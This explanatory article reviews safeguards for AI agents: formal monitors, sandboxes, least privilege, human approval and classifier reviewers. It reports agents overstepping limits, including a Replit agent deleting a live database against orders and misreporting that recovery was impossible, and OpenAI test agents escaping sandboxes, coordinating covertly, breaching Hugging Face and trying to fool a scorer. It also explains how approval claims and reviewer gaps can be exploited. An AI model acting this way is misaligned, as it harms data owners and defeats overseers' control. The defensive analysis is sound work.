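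Agents complicate the classical theory, partly because an email or bank transfer usually can't be undone once sent. Older monitors could sometimes hold back an action and release it later, which would solve the problem of the unconfirmed payment. An agent's checkpoint has to allow or block each action using only the information available beforehand.

Ray's exact result also assumes that the program can test every condition without error. When a rule depends on a fallible judge, as a ban on emailing personal data does, the guarantee is only probabilistic, and meeting it may require blocking many harmless actions. Ray calibrated 23 judge models on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them harmful. To keep the miss rate below 5 percent, his method had to block every instruction, whichever judge it used. With a target of 10 percent, Gemma 2 9B still blocked 78 percent of the harmless instructions.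 The method has to be cautious with so few harmful examples, so a larger sample might give better results.

A claim of approval can also mislead judges. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had approved the action, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

The number of possible recipients and amounts has no fixed limit either. A program can still enforce a daily cap exactly, but analysing the rules in advance can be harder. If rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether they are zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Ray describes a restricted language that avoids this problem, in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. The language can express spending caps, quotas and a ban on sending anything after a user revokes access.

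### When the rules are wrong

A flawed deterministic rule makes the same mistake every time. One of Reddy and colleagues' four checks covered baggage charges, and of the 42 calls it blocked, 40 were correct and should have been allowed. The checks for cancellations and passenger numbers blocked no correct calls. Each rule needs to be audited separately, because the overall gain in task success hid the faulty baggage check.

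An agent may still fail its task after a check correctly denies a call. On one airline task, the agent repeatedly triggered the same check until it failed. Designers must also decide what happens if the checking code crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, whereas LeanGuard denies it. For a refund, a delay is usually easier to correct than a payment to the wrong person.

Writing good rules can take years. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) notes that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop. The paper's policy for coding agents has 24 rules and many exceptions. The researchers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that it guarantees seven broader properties, for instance that secret data never leaves the local machine, whatever sequence of actions the agent tries. Attempting such a proof can expose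 a loophole in how several rules interact, but only if someone has thought to state the property.

### Commands whose effects are hard to see

The refund tool receives the amount and the payment method in separate fields, but a command-line tool receives a single string, which can start a script that reads files, deletes them or contacts a website. AgentSpec's rules for code look for suspicious text, such as a call to the delete command, but an agent can delete a file in many other ways. LeanGuard denies any command whose effect it can't determine, which would make it useless for most programming work.

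Tether, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere developed, runs the command first and judges its effects:

1. The command runs in a temporary layer over the file system, so its changes don't reach the real files. A local proxy holds any network request.
2. The software records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to a server.
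3. It translates these into simple actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file", and checks them against the rules.
4. If the rules allow every action, Tether saves the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether also labels files by sensitivity and updates the labels as data moves. This lets it catch harm from combinations of permitted actions. In the researchers' example, those actions are reading a confidential list of servers and uploading a public status report.

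| Command | Verdict | Label on the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Allowed | Public |
| Copy the server list into the report | Allowed | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | Denied | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule that checked only the command would have to allow both or deny both.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents, 344 with an attack and 1,590 without. Tether blocked every attack and wrongly stopped 4.7 percent of the harmless runs. Claude Code's auto mode, which relies on a model's judgement, blocked 91.6 percent of the attacks and stopped 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. Giving it Tether's policy in writing reduced the false alarms to 3.5 percent, but it then blocked only 89.2 percent of the attacks. It missed attacks that were hidden inside scripts and not visible in the command line.

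This comparison favours Tether because the researchers included only runs in which it could interpret every action, and they had refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks. They also tested Tether against an AI attacker, on only ten tasks. The attacker succeeded in 40 percent of tasks against an early version and in none after the researchers fixed the gaps it had found.

Some false alarms are hard to avoid. If an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search opens every file, including secret ones. Tether detects only that the command opened them, so it treats the agent as having read their contents and blocks later actions. It also can't follow data through a database or a background process, so it can only block operations that use them altogether.

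Sistla and colleagues concluded that, in 28 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22 percent in the other, no formal monitor could determine whether the agent was doing harm. For example, an agent that secretly adds a security flaw to a program it is supposed to edit writes to the same file as an honest agent would. Detecting the flaw requires a reviewer that understands the code, such as a person or another model, and either can miss it.

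## Permissions, sandboxes and human approval

Some attacks break no rule that a formal monitor can check. Sistla and colleagues note that such a monitor therefore could not prevent them without making the agent less useful. Permissions and sandboxes limit what the agent can reach, so they reduce the damage even when nobody recognises the harm. Most products also ask a person to approve actions that go beyond those limits, and researchers have now measured how often that person misses a dangerous one.

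### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its current task requires. An agent that prepares invoice payments needs to read invoices and look up suppliers. It doesn't need the payroll folder, permission to edit the supplier register, or a command line, which can replace almost any other tool.

Agents sometimes try to set up far more access than a task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A classifier blocked the change. If Claude had been working from an account that couldn't grant such roles, the change would have failed even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

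To use a mailbox or a database, an agent needs credentials, such as a password or an access key. Letting it use its owner's login is easiest, but then it can do everything the owner can, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted. An agent with its own account can have narrower rights and a separate log, and the company can disable that account without locking out the owner.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. If theft is equally likely at any point in a key's life, a stolen 90-day key has 45 days left on average, while a stolen one-hour key has 30 minutes. Short lifetimes do little to stop an agent from misusing its own key, since that takes seconds.

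A stronger measure is to keep the key away from the agent. In the web version of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the agent reaches the code-hosting site GitHub through a proxy program, using a restricted credential that only the proxy accepts. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only the permitted branch of the code, and then attaches the real key. An attacker who hijacks the agent can misuse its access during the session but can't steal the key.

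Spending and rate limits cap the damage from access that the agent does need. For payments,

largest possible loss = daily limit × days until someone notices.

With a limit of $2,000 a day and a weekly check of the accounts, a company could lose up to $14,000. Checking daily would cut that to $2,000, the same as lowering the limit to a seventh, but without delaying any payments. Rate limits similarly cap the damage from actions that have no price. In another case at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. A classifier caught this too, but a limit of a few deletions an hour would have kept most of the jobs running even without the classifier.

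### The Replit database and reversible actions

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He recovered the data, although by his account the agent had told him that he couldn't.

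Lemkin's instruction was text in the agent's context and did not restrict the agent's access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases. With that separation, the same command would have destroyed test data instead of live data.

The recovery depended on a copy of the data that the agent had not destroyed. A backup is much less useful if the agent's credentials can also delete it. The agent also wrongly stated that recovery was impossible, so people who rely on backups should test them before an emergency.

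Coding agents can have fairly broad freedom inside a project because version control, software that records every saved change, lets a developer go back to an earlier state. When it starts, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, checks whether the folder is under version control. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends edit access if it is and read-only access if it isn't. Codex also makes the folder that stores the project's history read-only, so a mistaken command in the sandbox can't erase the history needed to undo it.

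Version control can't restore changes that the developer hasn't yet saved to it, or recall an email. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a paper describing software for running agents, pairs irreversible actions such as deleting, sending and publishing with a confirmation step, and with cancellation where the tool supports it. A business can also make some irreversible actions reversible, for example by moving files to a recycling folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, or by holding outgoing payments for an hour.

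### Claude Code's sandbox

A sandbox applies least privilege to commands whose effects are hard to predict. Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to restrict each shell command and any program the command starts. Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 describes the limits.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair the checkout page of an online shop. The commands it runs can write to the project's folder and a temporary folder, but nowhere else. Even inside the project, they can't change Claude Code's settings files, because a command that could edit those files could give itself more permissions.

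Sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each address against a list of allowed ones. The list starts empty, so when a command first tries to download a software package, Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow the address.

Suppose the package contains a hostile script that looks for the developer's cloud passwords and tries to send them to an unknown server. By default, the script can read the passwords, because the sandbox blocks writing outside the project but lets commands read most of the computer. The proxy holds the upload until the developer approves the address. The developer can also keep the script from reading the real passwords by listing the password file as off limits or by masking it. On Linux, commands that read a masked file get a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real password only in requests to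 addresses the developer has chosen.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both network and filesystem isolation. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out private files, and without file limits, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

| | Claude Code on a developer's computer | Codex on a developer's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox when first installed | Off | On |
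| Where sandboxed commands can write | Working folder and a temporary folder | Working folder and temporary folders |
| Network | Closed except for approved addresses | Off; commands that need it require approval |
| Who approves exceptions | The user, or a classifier in auto mode | The user, or a reviewing model |

In the cloud version of Codex, the secrets needed to set up a project are available only during setup, and OpenAI's software removes them before the agent starts.

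Claude Code's sandbox has some large gaps. It covers shell commands but not the built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. An administrator can close the last two gaps. Running the entire program inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) puts the built-in tools behind the same boundary as shell commands.

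Even a complete sandbox leaves some risks. Anthropic warns that any setup with network access can leak data the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage its code. If the developer allows a code-sharing site for downloads, for instance, the agent may be able to publish private code there. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the site's name and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic.

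### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. It ran the agents in sandboxes, without the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents broke out of the sandboxes, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

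METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents also rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox.

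METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the secret codes that counted as answers. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained improperly, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had apparently not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

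OpenAI's account puts more weight on a search for the solutions themselves. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The motive for the attack is therefore less certain than its scale. In both accounts, the attacking agents were trying to pass a test and recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

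The sandboxes shared a server from which agents could install software, and OpenAI had given many of them the same credential for it. Agents came to use the server both to exchange messages and to reach the internet. In effect, the isolation of thousands of sandboxes depended on one program with undiscovered flaws.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
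|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Did not recognise the wider significance |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to the test and let it continue |
| July 4–5 | The shared server failed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked known routes |
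| July 7 | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Did not detect it |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| July 19–20 | Staff noticed suspicious activity and linked it to the break-in | Told Hugging Face and began containment |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the breach as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any time, and by July 25 it had halted all training and use of the main model involved. In June, though, the decision whether to stop them fell to on-call staff who saw one alert without the history behind it. A stop button is more useful if a company decides beforehand which events trigger it, and unapproved internet access from a hacking test is an obvious candidate.

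Since the incident, OpenAI has found that the instructions and harness from its ChatGPT product can make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. Its automatic reviewer, when run on records of the attack, flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results suggest that the lack of these safeguards contributed a great deal to the incident. They don't show that the safeguards would have prevented it, because 700 agents that share what they learn need only a few actions to get past the reviewer.

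OpenAI drew mostly old lessons, calling for least privilege, separation between systems, and several independent controls. It first blocked all outgoing network traffic from its research sandboxes and later removed the shared server.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

When an action would exceed an agent's limits, the harness can ask a person to approve it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because an attentive reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless.

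The better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

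The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so someone protecting a live customer database might read more carefully. But that person would have to be several times as attentive to be a reliable safeguard.

Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use, so a developer who used to see 50 a day would see eight. That should mostly solve the problem of fatigue, but even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. The greater benefit of a sandbox is therefore probably that it limits the damage from dangerous commands that people approve.

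People review some things more critically than others. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. A plan is in ordinary language and comes at a natural pause, whereas a shell command can be cryptic and interrupts other work. For the office assistant, one useful prompt would show the supplier's name, the amount and whether the account matches the register. Asking for approval of each file it opens would only teach the user to click yes.

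### Classifiers that approve in the user's place

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier makes these decisions. Harmless tools, such as file search, run without a check, and so do edits inside the project, which the user can undo. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls because they may contain injected instructions. Without this information, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user didn't name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

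A quick first check gives a one-word verdict and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates the action again, this time with written reasoning. Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
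|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode bearable to use, but it lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. The 17 percent miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so by a standard calculation the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but each revision did more harm than good.

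Auto mode still did far better than the testers. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The overlap is revealing:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a tired person, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

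Anthropic also compared real sessions that its monitoring had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained at least one seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. In another test, the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

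OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex, which considers only actions that go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have prompted a person for approval, but the reviewer handled them instead, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

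The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions, close to auto mode's rate, although the tests differ. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They warn that a model that hid its aims could write a harmless-looking request, or do harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

An agent that is denied permission for an action may try again. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Stopping to ask also lets the user step in when an agent is stuck on a forbidden approach.

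Auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. This is probably an improvement for most people, because they would otherwise have approved commands out of habit. Someone who reads each command would lose some protection. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the mode in isolated environments.

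### Official guidance, and what is binding

Official advice on agents is consistent about the basics. Singapore's January 2026 framework calls for limited access and set points for human approval. OWASP, a non-profit that advises software developers on security, warns in its 2025 list of language-model risks against "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. NIST, the US standards agency, has concentrated on identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and authorise and record their actions.

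The three differ mainly in their audience. OWASP writes for developers, while Singapore's document also covers managers and end users, as well as accountability when an agent fails. NIST's paper was an early step towards standards, so it contains more questions than answers.

All three recommend or consider some human control over important actions, but the experimental evidence for this safeguard is the least encouraging. Singapore's framework recognises automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system that has usually been right. A company could test its approvers by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally showing them a dangerous request that the software will not carry out.

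None of this guidance binds a private company by itself. NIST's general security controls are mandatory for US federal systems, and a customer can write any of these recommendations into a contract. Otherwise, the pressure on companies comes from ordinary law. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, and the attorney general alleges that the company "endangered the public" (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

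The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If California wins, companies will have a reason to follow voluntary guidance even where no law mentions agents, because ignoring well-known precautions would be harder to defend.

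### What the restrictions cost

People give an agent broad access so it can handle work they didn't plan for. A sandbox without internet access can't install a missing package, and an agent without access to the calendar can't move a meeting. When access is restricted, someone has to anticipate each need or approve or deny a request when it comes up, which removes some of the benefit of delegating the work.

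Many users respond to permission restrictions by removing them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which permits almost everything. Trębacz and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's own staff also remove restrictions.

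The protection a guardrail gives therefore depends on how many people keep it:

harm stopped = share of use with the guardrail on × share of harmful actions it blocks.

Suppose a strict setting blocks 95 percent of harmful actions but half of users turn it off, while a looser one blocks 85 percent and only 5 percent turn it off (all invented figures). The strict setting stops about 48 percent of the harm and the looser one about 81 percent. This assumes that users who turn a setting off face similar risks to those who keep it on. If the people who turn off the strict setting do the riskiest work, it stops even less of the harm.

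A company can make the strict setting compulsory. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex under requirements that administrators set and employees can't override, including that Codex must run in the sandbox. The network policy allows expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, so there is less temptation to look for a way around the sandbox.

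Compulsory limits still slow people down. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. The mode itself may account for only part of that increase, since keen users may have adopted it first, but approval prompts clearly take up working time.

It makes sense to focus human review on actions that are hard to undo. An agent that edits a copy of a project under version control can work with few interruptions, since the worst outcome is usually a few hours of lost work. An agent with access to a live database or a payment account should have a separate identity, a hard limit and a human reviewer who sees only a few requests a day.
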